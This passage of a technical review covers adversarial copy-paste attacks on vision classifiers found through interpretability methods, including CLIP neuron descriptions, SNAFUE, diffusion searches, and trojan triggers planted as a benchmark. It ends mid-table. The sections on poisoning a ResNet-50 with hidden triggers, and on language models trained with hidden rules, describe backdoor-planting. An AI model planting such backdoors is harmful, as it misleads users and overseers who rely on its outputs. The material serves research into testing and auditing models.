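The bracket is a number that depends on the image $I$, and it is large if the neuron is active on the patches that the head attends to. The vector after it is the same for every image. This version leaves out layer normalisation, which the experiments included. It also doesn't account for the neuron activating later neurons or changing where later heads attend.

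Gandelsman and colleagues compared this measure with ablation on layer 9 of ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. Replacing all the layer's activations with their averages left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%, while replacing the second-order effects with theirs left it at 29.6%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, which is plausible, but the two procedures aren't equivalent. The second-order version subtracts terms from the finished embedding, so the later layers can't compensate. The 29.6% therefore reflects how much information reaches the embedding through second-order effects rather than how CLIP would perform without the neurons.

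The second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, and each neuron's effect was significant for less than 2% of images.

### Turning a neuron into a list of words

If a neuron's contribution passed through only one head, it would always lie along the same direction, $P W^h w$. With several heads, the contribution mixes several directions, and the mixture can vary from image to image. Gandelsman and colleagues still found that one direction per neuron was nearly enough. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed when they replaced each second-order effect with $x(I)\,r + b$, where $r$ is the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects (the direction along which they vary most), $x(I)$ is its strength on image $I$, and $b$ is the average effect.

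In layer 9, this direction accounted for 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects and 11.0% of the variance in effects measured by ablation. About half of the variance in the second-order effects lies in other directions, but apparently it seldom affects which class scores highest.

A single direction approximates a neuron's effect less well in CLIP models with a convolutional encoder. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied RN50x16, a larger relative of the model in which Goh and colleagues found the finance neuron. Using one direction per neuron lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four brought it back to 70.0%. Using a separate direction for each pair of neuron and head did not lower accuracy, though this follows almost directly from the formula, which contains only one fixed vector per head. The pairs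 can be more specific than the neuron. For example, one neuron was most active on butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was largest for butterflies on clothing. A single direction for this neuron would blur that distinction.

The direction $r$ lies in the same space as CLIP's caption embeddings, so Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate it as a weighted sum of words:

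$$r \approx \sum_j \gamma_j t_j.$$

Here $t_j$ is the embedding of word $j$ in a list of the 30,000 most common English words, and only a few of the weights $\gamma_j$ are nonzero. The algorithm picks the word that best matches the part of $r$ still unexplained, recalculates the weights, and repeats. With 128 words per neuron, accuracy was close to the original.

The top four words for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", which suggests that the neuron is polysemantic and responds to both boats and certain road vehicles. The top words for another neuron were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent".

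The recovered accuracy shows that the sums approximate the directions well, but not that each word is right. An algorithm that can choose 128 words from 30,000 could probably fit many directions unrelated to any neuron. The words also describe what the neuron adds to the embedding, while an attack needs pictures that activate the neuron. The images with the largest second-order effects matched the leading descriptions, which is evidence that the words fit such pictures too, although some of these images showed things the descriptions didn't mention.

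### Scoring words for a pair of classes

Let $t_{\text{true}}$ and $t_{\text{wrong}}$ be the caption embeddings of the class that the picture shows and the class that the attacker wants. Their difference,

$$v = t_{\text{wrong}} - t_{\text{true}},$$

is the direction that favours the wrong class over the true one. Gandelsman and colleagues selected the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 with the largest $|v \cdot r_n|$, and gave each word the score

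$$s_j = \sum_n \gamma_{j,n}\,(v \cdot r_n).$$

A word scores highly if it has a large weight in neurons that matter for choosing between the two classes.

Take the word "elephant" and three neurons with invented numbers:

| Neuron | Alignment with the wrong class, $v \cdot r_n$ | Weight of "elephant", $\gamma_{j,n}$ | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| B | −0.20 | −0.40 | +0.08 |
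| C | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

The total is 0.18. Neuron B counts in favour of the word even though both of its numbers are negative, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Replacing $r_n$ with $-r_n$ would reverse the signs of both numbers without changing their product. The selection of neurons uses absolute values for the same reason.

An attacker can use the score to find words that they would miss by comparing captions. In the paper's example, the attacker wants CLIP to mistake a cat for a dog. The caption embedding for "elephant" may be no closer to "dog" than to "cat". But if a neuron that is active on elephants also adds something dog-like to the embedding, putting an elephant next to the cat should move the prediction towards "dog".

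### The attack and its baselines

For each pair of classes, the researchers filtered out synonyms of the wrong class and gave the 25 highest-scoring words to the language model LLaMA 3. They asked it for 50 short scene descriptions that named the true class, used as many of the words as possible, and didn't mention the wrong class. They discarded any that did mention it, chose ten of the rest at random, and used the text-to-image model DeepFloyd IF to generate ten images from each. CLIP then classified each image as one of the two classes.

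They ran the experiment three times for each pair. They removed by hand any pictures that showed the wrong class or didn't show the true one. Without this step, a picture with a real deer in the background could have counted as a successful attack on "dog".

The baseline attacks used the same language model and image generator but different words. One baseline took its words from 100 random neurons. Another used neuron directions computed from the effects of ablation, which Gandelsman and colleagues call *indirect effects*. The third used the words whose embeddings were most similar to $v$, without using any neurons.

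Words from the second-order effects fooled CLIP with between 5.3 and 22.7 pictures out of 100. The lowest rate, 5.3 (±1.9), was for horses that CLIP should mistake for automobiles. The table compares the methods on the other four pairs, with standard deviations over the three runs in brackets:

| True class → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
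|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog → deer | 0.3 (±0.5) | 6.3 (±4.8) | 3.3 (±0.9) | 22.7 (±0.5) |
| bird → frog | 0.3 (±0.5) | 1.0 (±1.4) | 5.0 (±2.9) | 8.0 (±4.5) |
| ship → truck | 0.0 (±0.0) | 0.0 (±0.0) | 0.0 (±0.0) | 5.7 (±0.9) |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 (±1.9) | 0.0 (±0.0) | 1.3 (±0.9) | 7.0 (±4.5) |

The advantage is clearest for dogs and deer, where the second-order words did more than three times as well as the next-best method. It is also fairly clear for ships and trucks, where no other method fooled CLIP even once.

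For birds and frogs, the scores for the second-order words and the similar words overlap. Each run's score is a whole number of pictures, so the published figures imply that the second-order runs scored either 2, 9 and 13 or 3, 7 and 14, and that the similar-word runs scored either 1, 6 and 8 or 2, 4 and 9. With scores this varied, three runs per method can't establish which method is better. For ships and automobiles, the worst second-order run scored 1 or 2, below the best run with random neurons, which scored 4.

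The small spread for dogs and deer could be due to chance. If CLIP misclassified each picture independently with a probability of 22.7%, runs of 100 pictures would typically differ from the average by about 4. Pictures generated from the same description also aren't independent, so one unusually effective scene could account for up to ten successes. A gap of 16 pictures is still hard to explain by chance.

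Averaged over the four pairs, the second-order words also did better, succeeding with about 11 pictures out of 100, compared with 2.4 for similar words. But the paper gives success rates for only five of the 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and two of those five start from "ship".

### Did the neurons make the difference?

The similar-words baseline is the most informative comparison because it uses CLIP's own embeddings but no neurons. However, the manual filtering may have put this baseline at a disadvantage. Words close to "truck" are more likely to produce a picture with an actual truck in it, which the researchers would have removed. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report how many pictures they removed for each method or whether they replaced them. If they didn't replace them, each removal would have counted as a failure.

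The methods also draw on different data. The similar words come only from caption embeddings, while the neurons' directions come from CLIP's responses to thousands of photographs. The second-order words could do better only because they reflect what the image encoder confuses. Principal components of the image embeddings would reflect this too, without any neurons. Decomposing those components into words and running the same attack would show whether the neurons add anything.

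The random-neurons baseline is easier to beat. Most random neurons have little to do with the two classes, so beating them mainly shows that choosing relevant neurons helps. A harder test would generate many random directions, keep the 100 most aligned with $v$, and decompose these into words. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), similar random baselines did about as well as trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against their 0.72 for causal editing.

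The researchers also mapped how much each part of some successful pictures contributed to the wrong answer. The added objects contributed most, and the object from the true class contributed least. This makes it less likely that a badly drawn dog or horse caused the error. But the maps don't show whether the added objects activated the selected neurons, and the researchers didn't hold those neurons at their normal values to see whether the attack still worked.

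### Attack success as a measure of interpretation quality

Gandelsman and colleagues propose using their attack to measure interpretability techniques, with "better understanding leading to improved attacks". The attack takes little compute, needs no optimisation, and tests descriptions on new images. It is less certain that it measures the quality of an interpretation.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) checks how much existing quality measures for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) vary when only the random seed changes, whether they agree with the ground truth on synthetic SAEs, and whether they distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two widely used measures failed more than one of these checks.

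Attack success would have trouble passing the same checks. For two of the four pairs in the table, the standard deviation of the second-order result is more than half of its mean. For ships and trucks, three methods scored zero, so attack success can't rank those methods. The change in CLIP's similarity scores would be a more sensitive measure. Nobody knows the correct description of these neurons, but planted triggers would provide a known answer.

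The result also depends on the language model and the image generator. Using the same two models for every method makes the comparison fairer, but some correct words are still hard to draw. For example, "governance", one of the leading words for another neuron, is harder to draw than "yacht". A method that produces concrete nouns will tend to do better than an equally accurate method that produces abstract ones. A newer image generator that follows instructions more closely might also raise the success rate, even if the interpretation stayed the same.

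The instructions to LLaMA 3 may also have allowed a different kind of attack, in which written text in the picture misleads CLIP regardless of what the neurons do. The instructions were to turn place names into something visible, and one of the suggestions was a sign with the name written on it. The paper doesn't report how many of the successful pictures contained writing.

More fundamentally, the measure rewards finding concepts that the model confuses. An accurate description of a neuron that responds only to ships doesn't help the attacker, because it identifies no unrelated object to paste into the scene. A method that describes most neurons badly could still score well by finding a few useful overlaps between concepts. If CLIP represented every concept separately, even perfect descriptions would produce few attacks of this kind. This dependence on the model affects comparisons between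 models, but not comparisons between methods on the same model.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that they didn't study interactions between neurons, and that one neuron's activity could prevent another from activating. An accurate word could fail for this reason.

### Comparisons based on predictions

Generated images can also test descriptions even if they cause no errors. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, compared ways of describing what a vision model relies on to recognise an object. They built 130 object detectors with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score unless the background is a beach. For each description, they generated ten images that should score high if the description was correct and ten that should score low,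 and measured how often the detector's response matched these predictions.

They also scored the true description of each detector, which gives an upper limit for the whole procedure, including the image generator. If, hypothetically, the true description predicted only 80% of responses, a method that reached 78% would have little room to improve. Gandelsman and colleagues have no such limit, so we can't tell whether 5.7 trucks out of 100 is close to the best possible result.

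Li and colleagues' method is an AI agent that proposes a description, generates images to test it, and revises it if the predictions fail. It did better than an agent that doesn't revise, and better than a method modelled on MILAN, which describes only the highest-scoring images. The final comparison resembles the test the agent uses to revise its descriptions, which gives the agent an advantage. The researchers also ran the agent that doesn't revise ten times and kept its best-scoring description, but repeated attempts alone did not match the gains from revision. On detectors with strong dependencies, a language model that compared the descriptions with the true ones preferred the new agent's only about 60% of the time, so the difference in meaning seems modest.

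The agent often missed one of two attributes when either was enough for a high score. It found both for only one in five of these detectors, compared with four out of five detectors that required both attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The researchers suspect that it stops after finding one. They also acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the generated images, particularly for rare concepts.

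The choice of counterexamples also matters for text. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* describes a way to select sentences that closely resemble those that activate a feature but shouldn't activate it. These sentences expose overly broad descriptions better than less similar ones do. A method that looks accurate on easy negative examples may look worse on these.

Dreyer and colleagues compared their gradient-based estimate of each SAE feature's contribution with several alternatives, without using an image generator. They set the features to zero in order of estimated importance, which should make CLIP's score for the class fall faster when the estimate is better. Their estimate worked best, but the test did not use the features' labels.

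In a separate experiment, Dreyer and colleagues used the features' labels to alter images. They trained a classifier for skin lesions on CLIP embeddings, and two of its most influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. They then trained another classifier with random variation added along the direction for red, so that it would rely less on this feature. The same change to the images lowered its accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. This is stronger evidence that the attack depends on the targeted direction than the success rates for dogs and deer, although a comparison with other colours would strengthen it further.

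How much an interpretation seems to help depends heavily on what the competing method is allowed to use. In *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), agents had to predict the decisions of 720 language models trained to follow hidden rules. Every agent saw ten examples of a model's behavior, and some also got the output of an interpretability tool. When the models gave true explanations of their rules, relying on those explanations worked at least as well as any tool that examines a model's internals. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs gave no reliable benefit.

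In Gandelsman and colleagues' baseline without neurons, the attacker had much less to work with. The researchers didn't ask LLaMA 3 which objects might make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, or try words on CLIP and keep the ones that worked. Goh and colleagues found "rifle" and "pizza" in roughly the second way. Either approach might fool CLIP more often than the similar words, which fooled it with 3.3 pictures out of 100, and would better test whether an attacker needs the neurons.

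## Synthesised features and the search for natural patches

Gandelsman and colleagues started from descriptions of neurons. In 2021, Casper and colleagues instead started from optimised patches. People interpreted these patches and used the descriptions to choose photographs to paste into images. In 2022, Casper and colleagues automated most of this work with a search called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings).

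In this approach, the interpretation is a claim about the whole classifier, so no unit needs a label. For example, the claim might be that the network classifies a bee next to colourful balls as a fly. A successful attack can support that claim without showing which units are responsible.

### Optimising a patch through an image generator

Optimising the pixels of a patch directly usually produces a fine, incoherent texture that is hard to describe. In the 2021 study, Casper and colleagues instead optimised the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. Changing these activations tends to change shapes, colours and objects rather than individual pixels.

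They inserted the feature in three ways. For a patch attack, they generated a small square picture and pasted it into a photograph. For a region attack, they changed part of the generator's activations while it produced a whole scene, so that the feature blended in. For a generalised patch attack, they cut the altered area out of such a scene and pasted it into other images. Patch attacks generally worked best, although each patch covered only a sixteenth of the image.

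If $\delta$ is the change to the generator's activations, the optimiser looks for

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big) + R\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $A$ produces the altered image from a source image $x$, a random transformation $t$ (such as blur or rotation) and a random position $l$. $C$ is the classifier under attack, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that $C$ assigns to the target class. $R$ penalises unwanted properties of the feature.

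Averaging the loss over images and positions favours features that work everywhere. Suppose one patch gives the target a probability of 0.9 on half the photographs and 0.01 on the rest, while another gives it 0.3 on all of them. Their average cross-entropy losses are 2.36 and 1.20, so optimisation favours the second patch, even if that patch never makes the target the top prediction.

The easiest way to make a network predict "fly" may be to draw a fly, which would reveal very little. Casper and colleagues therefore added terms that disguise the feature:

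$$R(a) = \lambda_1 TV(a) + \lambda_2 L_D(p) + \lambda_3 H(C'(p)) - \lambda_4 L(C'(p), y_{\text{target}}).$$

Here, $a$ is the altered image, $p$ is the patch alone, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The total variation $TV$ measures differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it discourages fine patterns. $L_D$ is low if a second network, the discriminator, classifies the patch as a real photograph. $H$ is the entropy of an auxiliary classifier $C'$'s prediction for the patch, which is low if $C'$ confidently assigns the patch to some class. The last term has a minus sign because the attacker wants $C'$ to give the target class a low probability. The formula doesn't specify what the patch should look like instead.

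As a baseline, the researchers shrank photographs of the target class to patch size and pasted them in. The classifier, a ResNet-50, gave the target a mean confidence of only 0.0024 with these patches, and 0.0018 with patches cut from the middle of such photographs. A small picture of the target is therefore not usually enough to change the classification. But a synthesised patch might still work by containing a more concentrated version of the target's features. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" looks like a crane (the bird), and the network classifies it as a crane when shown the patch alone. Casper and colleagues noticed that the patch also has pufferfish-like colours and patterning, which may become more prominent when it is small. The disguise terms can't fully prevent this because they are computed on an enlarged version of the patch.

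The patches also worked to some extent when printed. The researchers generated another 100, printed the ten with the highest mean confidence, and photographed each next to nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. Across the 90 photographs, the mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half the confidence the patches had achieved digitally. The results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.318. They also cover only the ten best patches, and the other 90 would probably have done worse.

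### A traffic light next to a bee

For the copy-paste tests, Casper and colleagues left out the disguise terms. They optimised several features to make the network mistake bees for flies, and noticed coloured circles in the results. Traffic lights also have coloured circles, so they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence.

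Similarly, the features that changed the classification from Indian elephant to African elephant suggested pasting in something blue. Neither idea would have been easy to get from pictures optimised only to look like the target class. The researchers made such pictures for comparison and found little sign of traffic lights in those for "fly", and no more blue in those for African elephants than in those for Indian elephants. They suggest that optimising on photographs of the source class helps when the two classes are similar, because it then favours features that change the classification, for example from bee to fly. This is plausible, but they judged the pictures by eye and compared only four pairs of classes.

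We also don't know how often the traffic light fools the network. For most of the attacks, including this one, the researchers allowed themselves up to ten natural patches. They then showed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted object most raised the network's confidence in the target. These examples show that the combination can fool the network, but calculating a success rate would require the results for the other 44 photographs. The researchers call this evaluation a proof of concept.

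### Hidden motifs

When a synthesised patch with coloured circles changes a model's prediction, the circles might not be the cause. The optimiser adjusts everything in the patch that affects the prediction, including details that people don't notice or can't describe. Casper and colleagues call these details *hidden motifs*. Hidden motifs are the main reason for testing an interpretation with natural objects.

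Pictures made with an image generator can still contain the invisible perturbations that the generator was supposed to avoid. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks with diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. If the gradient of an ordinary classifier nudges each step towards the wrong class, the finished picture can look almost the same as one made without the nudges, but the classifier still gets it wrong because the nudges have added such a perturbation.

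Collins and colleagues weakened this effect by averaging the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies of the picture. Casper and colleagues' random transformations should help for a similar reason. Collins and colleagues also steered the generator with a prompt naming both the true class and the target, so that visible parts of the target would appear. They made these pictures to fool a ResNet-50 and then tested them on eight other classifiers:

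| Attack | Error rate on the other classifiers |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary photographs) | 2.9–10.9% |
| Invisible changes to pixels | 4.4–11.8% |
| Diffusion with plain classifier guidance | 29.7–44.3% |
| NatADiff | 45.3–72.1% |

A perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one network should rarely fool others, so the high rates for NatADiff suggest that visible features contribute more to its success. However, the comparison leaves out generated pictures without any attack, which classifiers may often misjudge anyway. The visible features also make it harder to tell what counts as a mistake, since a network that labels a burger "banana" is less clearly wrong if the burger has parts of a banana in it. The disguise terms were meant to solve this problem.

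An image generator can produce features that people miss even when nobody has optimised it against the target model. *MAGIC* (2024) reports that earlier researchers asked a text-to-image model for stop signs without the usual shape, colour, text or pattern. Object detectors often still detected a stop sign in the resulting patches, although people were less likely to notice one.

No optimiser has adjusted the pixels of a natural photograph of a traffic light to fool this classifier. If photographs of many different traffic lights, used as patches, all make the classifier label bees as flies, the cause is probably something that traffic lights have in common. This would be good evidence that the error isn't caused by a hidden motif that exists only in the synthesised patch.

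Using natural patches doesn't quite rule out hidden features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit bugs in a classifier from those that exploit *non-robust features*, which help to predict the class but mean nothing to people. Once the perturbations were large enough, most of the attacks in that study used non-robust features. Natural photographs can also contain such features, and a traffic light might share one with flies.

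A natural object also does not show which of its visible properties matters. A traffic light, for example, has round lamps, bright colours, a dark casing and straight edges. To test whether the coloured circles are responsible, one could paste in buttons or billiard balls, and then a traffic light without its colours.

### How SNAFUE finds natural patches

People had to look at the synthesised patches and think of the traffic light. SNAFUE uses the classifier's representation to find natural images that resemble the patches. Casper and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

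For each pair of source and target classes, they synthesised 30 patches and kept the ten that worked best. They ran these ten and 265,457 natural images through the network and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer. (The sizes they list for their image sources add up to only 245,457.) The natural images showed objects, scenes and surfaces, and four were triggers for a separate experiment on planted trojans. Each image needs to go through the network only once because the stored activations can be reused for every attack. Pasting every image into photographs of every source class would take far longer.

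The similarity between a natural image and a synthesised patch is the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors. Before calculating this, the researchers gave more weight to units that responded consistently to the synthesised patches. If the activation of unit $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ across the ten patches, its weight is

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right).$$

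A unit with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. If the mean were 0.4 instead, the weight would be zero. The researchers also multiplied each patch's activations by a number reflecting how well the patch fooled the network. As they describe it, this only eliminates the least effective patch, whose number is zero. It doesn't affect the other patches because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector.

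Next, they removed natural images that looked too much like the target class, meaning those for which the network ranked the target among its ten most likely classes. From the rest, they took the 300 most similar to any of the synthesised patches. They pasted each one at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class and kept the ten pasted images that most raised the network's confidence in the target class.

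The filter is imperfect. When the researchers searched for patches that would make hippopotamuses look like Indian elephants, it let through pictures of African elephants.

SNAFUE matches vectors without using a description, and people name the common feature only after seeing the ten final images. Some sets were easy to name. Patches showing cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and patches showing young children made it mistake bicycles built for two for tricycles. Other sets had no obvious theme, or had several. The patches that made the network mistake redbones for vizslas, another breed of dog, variously showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell from looking which of these mattered.

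The researchers also tried to automate the naming by having one model caption each image and ChatGPT summarise the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. For images of black and white birds that made the network predict "killer whale", the summary mentioned birds but not their colours, which were probably the important part. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) includes a related method that uses CLIP to describe a synthesised feature and a diffusion model to redraw it.

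### How often the natural patches worked

Casper and colleagues first looked for natural patches for nine published copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, three each from Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and their own 2021 study. They found working patches for all nine, and most of the features resembled those people had chosen. Carter and colleagues had attacked a different network, InceptionV1, so some of these associations may come from the training data rather than from one model. The three attacks from Hernandez and colleagues are weaker evidence because each involves a single photograph, and with 300 candidates to try on it, some success is likely even if the matching adds nothing.

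A larger test used each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the source and the five classes that the network most often confused with it as targets, giving 5,000 attacks with ten natural patches each. Another 100 attacks paired unrelated classes, with ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related objects as targets. The table shows how many patches had a success rate of at least 50%. The success rate is the share of photographs classified as the target with the patch, minus the share classified that way without it.

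| Patches | Number tested | At least 50% successful |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all final patches | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Similar classes, best patch of each attack | 5,000 | 963 |
| Similar classes, cut-outs of the target class | not stated | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic, all final patches | 1,000 | 1 |

The cut-outs went through the same degree of screening, so they show how well pieces of the real target can do, and 6.9% is respectable by comparison. They did much better than the natural patches in the 2021 study, which had a mean confidence of 0.0024, but the conditions were easier. The classes were similar, the patches covered about 15% of the image instead of 6%, and only the best ones counted.

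In all but one of the 5,000 attacks between similar classes, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph. This result is less impressive because each attack had 500 chances to succeed, with ten patches each tried on 50 photographs.

The attacks on clothing are more relevant to hidden motifs. The synthesised patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, while only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. If the synthesised patches worked because of features that people could recognise, we might expect more of their natural counterparts to work as well. But the natural patches could also have failed because the collection didn't contain the right objects, the cosine matching missed them, or natural objects have the right feature in too weak a form. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the limitation lies in SNAFUE or in copy-paste attacks generally.

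### Selection by outcome

The last step of SNAFUE keeps only the patches that work. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, since one reliable patch is enough to show that the network has a problem. But it makes the results much weaker as evidence for an interpretation, because ten successful patches could be left over from 300 candidates, of which 290 failed. If all 300 resembled the synthesised feature, the resemblance would have correctly predicted success for only one candidate in thirty.

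The names of the features have the same problem. If most of the ten survivors show cats, someone might conclude that cats make envelopes look like cartons, but many of the 290 rejected images may also show cats. Even if they don't, the name describes only the patches that worked and hasn't been tested on new ones. To test it, the researchers would have to collect new photographs of cats, paste all of them into new photographs of envelopes, and compare the success rate with that of dogs or teapots.

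The traffic light was a better test in this respect, because Casper and colleagues came up with the interpretation of coloured circles before they looked for an object that fitted it. They still chose from up to ten patches and showed only the best photographs, so the test lacks a success rate.

Selection can also inflate the success rates. Suppose each of 300 patches really works on 30% of photographs. In a test on 50 photographs, some patches will do better than 30% by luck, and the best ten will average about 44%. Testing those ten on other photographs would bring the average back to 30%. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, and SNAFUE used all 50 for screening, so its final success rates seem to come from the same photographs.

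It is also unclear how much the synthesised patches contribute. In a further experiment with 100 pairs of classes, screening more natural images improved the final patches, but the number of synthesised patches, from 4 to 64, made little difference. Casper and colleagues think the synthesised patches are largely redundant, so a few are enough. That may be right, but we would see the same result if the good final patches were mainly due to the screening. They don't report results for 300 candidates chosen at random from the natural images, which would distinguish the two explanations.

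### Searching with diffusion models

Newer studies use diffusion models to generate the misleading images. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) introduced this approach for patches that fool object detectors. The patches looked natural when a text prompt guided the optimisation, but patches made without the prompt that fooled the detectors equally well no longer looked natural.

The closest successor to SNAFUE is a search for images in which vision-language models see objects that aren't there, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*. For each of 380 objects, they optimised the inputs $c$ of a diffusion model to produce an image $q(c)$ that minimises

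$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid q(c)) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object} \mid q(c))\big).$$

The first term is low if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see the object. The second is low if a separate object detector finds no such object, so it serves the same purpose as the disguise terms. The researchers then retrieved similar real images from a collection of billions and kept those that fooled the model but not the detector. For each of these, they retrieved 50 more that were similar but not near-duplicates, and kept the ones that passed the same test.

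Augustin and colleagues compared searching for real images with optimised images and with text descriptions alone, a comparison that SNAFUE lacks. They had a language model describe scenes that might make an AI see the object by mistake. The optimised images started from the same descriptions and found 1.6 to 2.2 times as many misleading real images, depending on the model tested. For PaliGemma, a small model from Google, the totals were 221,700 with optimised images and 99,300 with descriptions alone. Some of the advantage could come from searching with pictures instead of text. Searching with the generated pictures before optimisation would have separated this effect from that of optimisation.

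The optimised queries also revealed stranger associations. PaliGemma reported a leopard in photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues point out that "leopard beads" exist, although the photographs showed a different kind. They proposed this explanation after finding the error and did not test it.

The researchers checked whether the answers were wrong. In a random sample of ten images per object for PaliGemma, 5.2% contained the object after all and 7.8% were ambiguous. They also asked the question in eleven other ways. PaliGemma still said "yes" 71.6% of the time on average, but 31% of the time when the wording was close to a question from its training. Some of the mistakes therefore depend on the question the researchers used for selection.

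The effect of selection is easiest to see in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026). In this attack, a language model describes possible edits to a photograph, such as a different background, weather or material. An image editor carries them out, and the search keeps and combines the edits that bring the classifier closest to an error. The search can query the classifier up to 100 times per photograph, and a separate check rejects images in which the main object has changed.

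Song and colleagues then applied the successful edits, without changing the wording, to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. They also tested edits from a simplified search that had no guidance about the kinds of edit, no feedback and no combining:

| Classifier | Photographs used in the search | New photographs | New photographs, simplified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 89.3% | 36.7% | 27.5% |
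| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 34.6% | 25.7% |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 39.4% | 24.4% |

The first column measures whether any attempted edit fooled the classifier on a given photograph. The second measures how well a successful edit predicts errors on photographs not used to choose it. Since each edit is a sentence, the second column also tests the description.

Even the figures for new photographs overstate the effect of the edits, because they include photographs that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. The last column understates how well the simplified search's edits work, because Song and colleagues counted a class as a complete failure if a search found no successful edit for it, and the simplified search had more such classes.

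The edits also don't seem to reveal much about any particular classifier. Edits found by attacking Swin fooled ResNet-50 on 49.5% of the new photographs, more often than they fooled Swin itself. Many of the edits may simply make objects harder to recognise.

*UNBOX* (2026) describes a method that refines prompts for an image generator until a classifier is confident in a class, using only the classifier's output probabilities. The words in the best prompts serve as an explanation. For "daisy", they pointed to background vegetation rather than the flower. The researchers note that a poor match between the words and the class may reflect a real bias in the classifier rather than a failure of the method. Someone could test this for daisies by pasting them onto bare pavement, removing them from photographs of meadows, and comparing how much each change affects the prediction.

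## Planted triggers as a test with a known answer

An odd explanation, such as background vegetation for "daisy", is hard to mark right or wrong because nobody knows what the classifier has learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a trojan. They train the network to associate a trigger they choose with a wrong output, then check whether an interpretability method leads people to that trigger. Li and colleagues' object detectors and the hidden rules in *Pando* were versions of the same idea.

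Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from planted triggers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. An ordinary test set can't expose a trojan unless some of its images contain the trigger. A method that finds the trigger without such images has therefore correctly predicted how the network behaves on inputs outside the user's data.

### Twelve trojans in one classifier

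The researchers altered or relabelled a small fraction of the images in ImageNet, then trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes through the dataset. They chose the target classes at random.

| Type | Triggers | Images poisoned per trojan | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0–100% |
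| Natural feature | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 1 in 1,500 | 30.8–42.8% |

For a patch trojan, the researchers pasted a small picture at a random place in a photograph and changed the photograph's label. They blurred the patch's edges because the network might otherwise have learned to react to any sharp-edged square. For a style trojan, an algorithm redrew the whole photograph in the style of another picture. For a natural-feature trojan, they changed only labels. For example, they used a detector to find photographs that already contained a fork and relabelled these as "cicada".

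Half of the patch and style trojans work on any image. The others work only on images of a single source class, so the green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but should not change its labels for other objects. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers added the same trigger to images of other classes without changing their labels. Planting all the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

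### How often people recognised the trigger

Casper and colleagues tested nine ways of synthesising or finding pictures that reveal a trigger. TABOR, a method from security research, optimises a trigger while penalising its size. Four methods use activation maximisation, combining two targets (the output for the wrong class or units inside the network) with two ways of building the picture (from waves of different frequencies, called Fourier, or with a small network that computes the colour at each position, called a CPPN). Another method optimises the pixels of a patch directly. The last three are the feature-level patches from the 2021 study, a new version of them that fine-tunes the whole image generator, and SNAFUE.

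Nine surveys each showed 100 people ten pictures per trojan from one method and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options. A tenth survey showed 100 people the pictures from all nine methods. Nobody took more than one survey, and random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figure for each type of trojan is the average of the published results for its four trojans.

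| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
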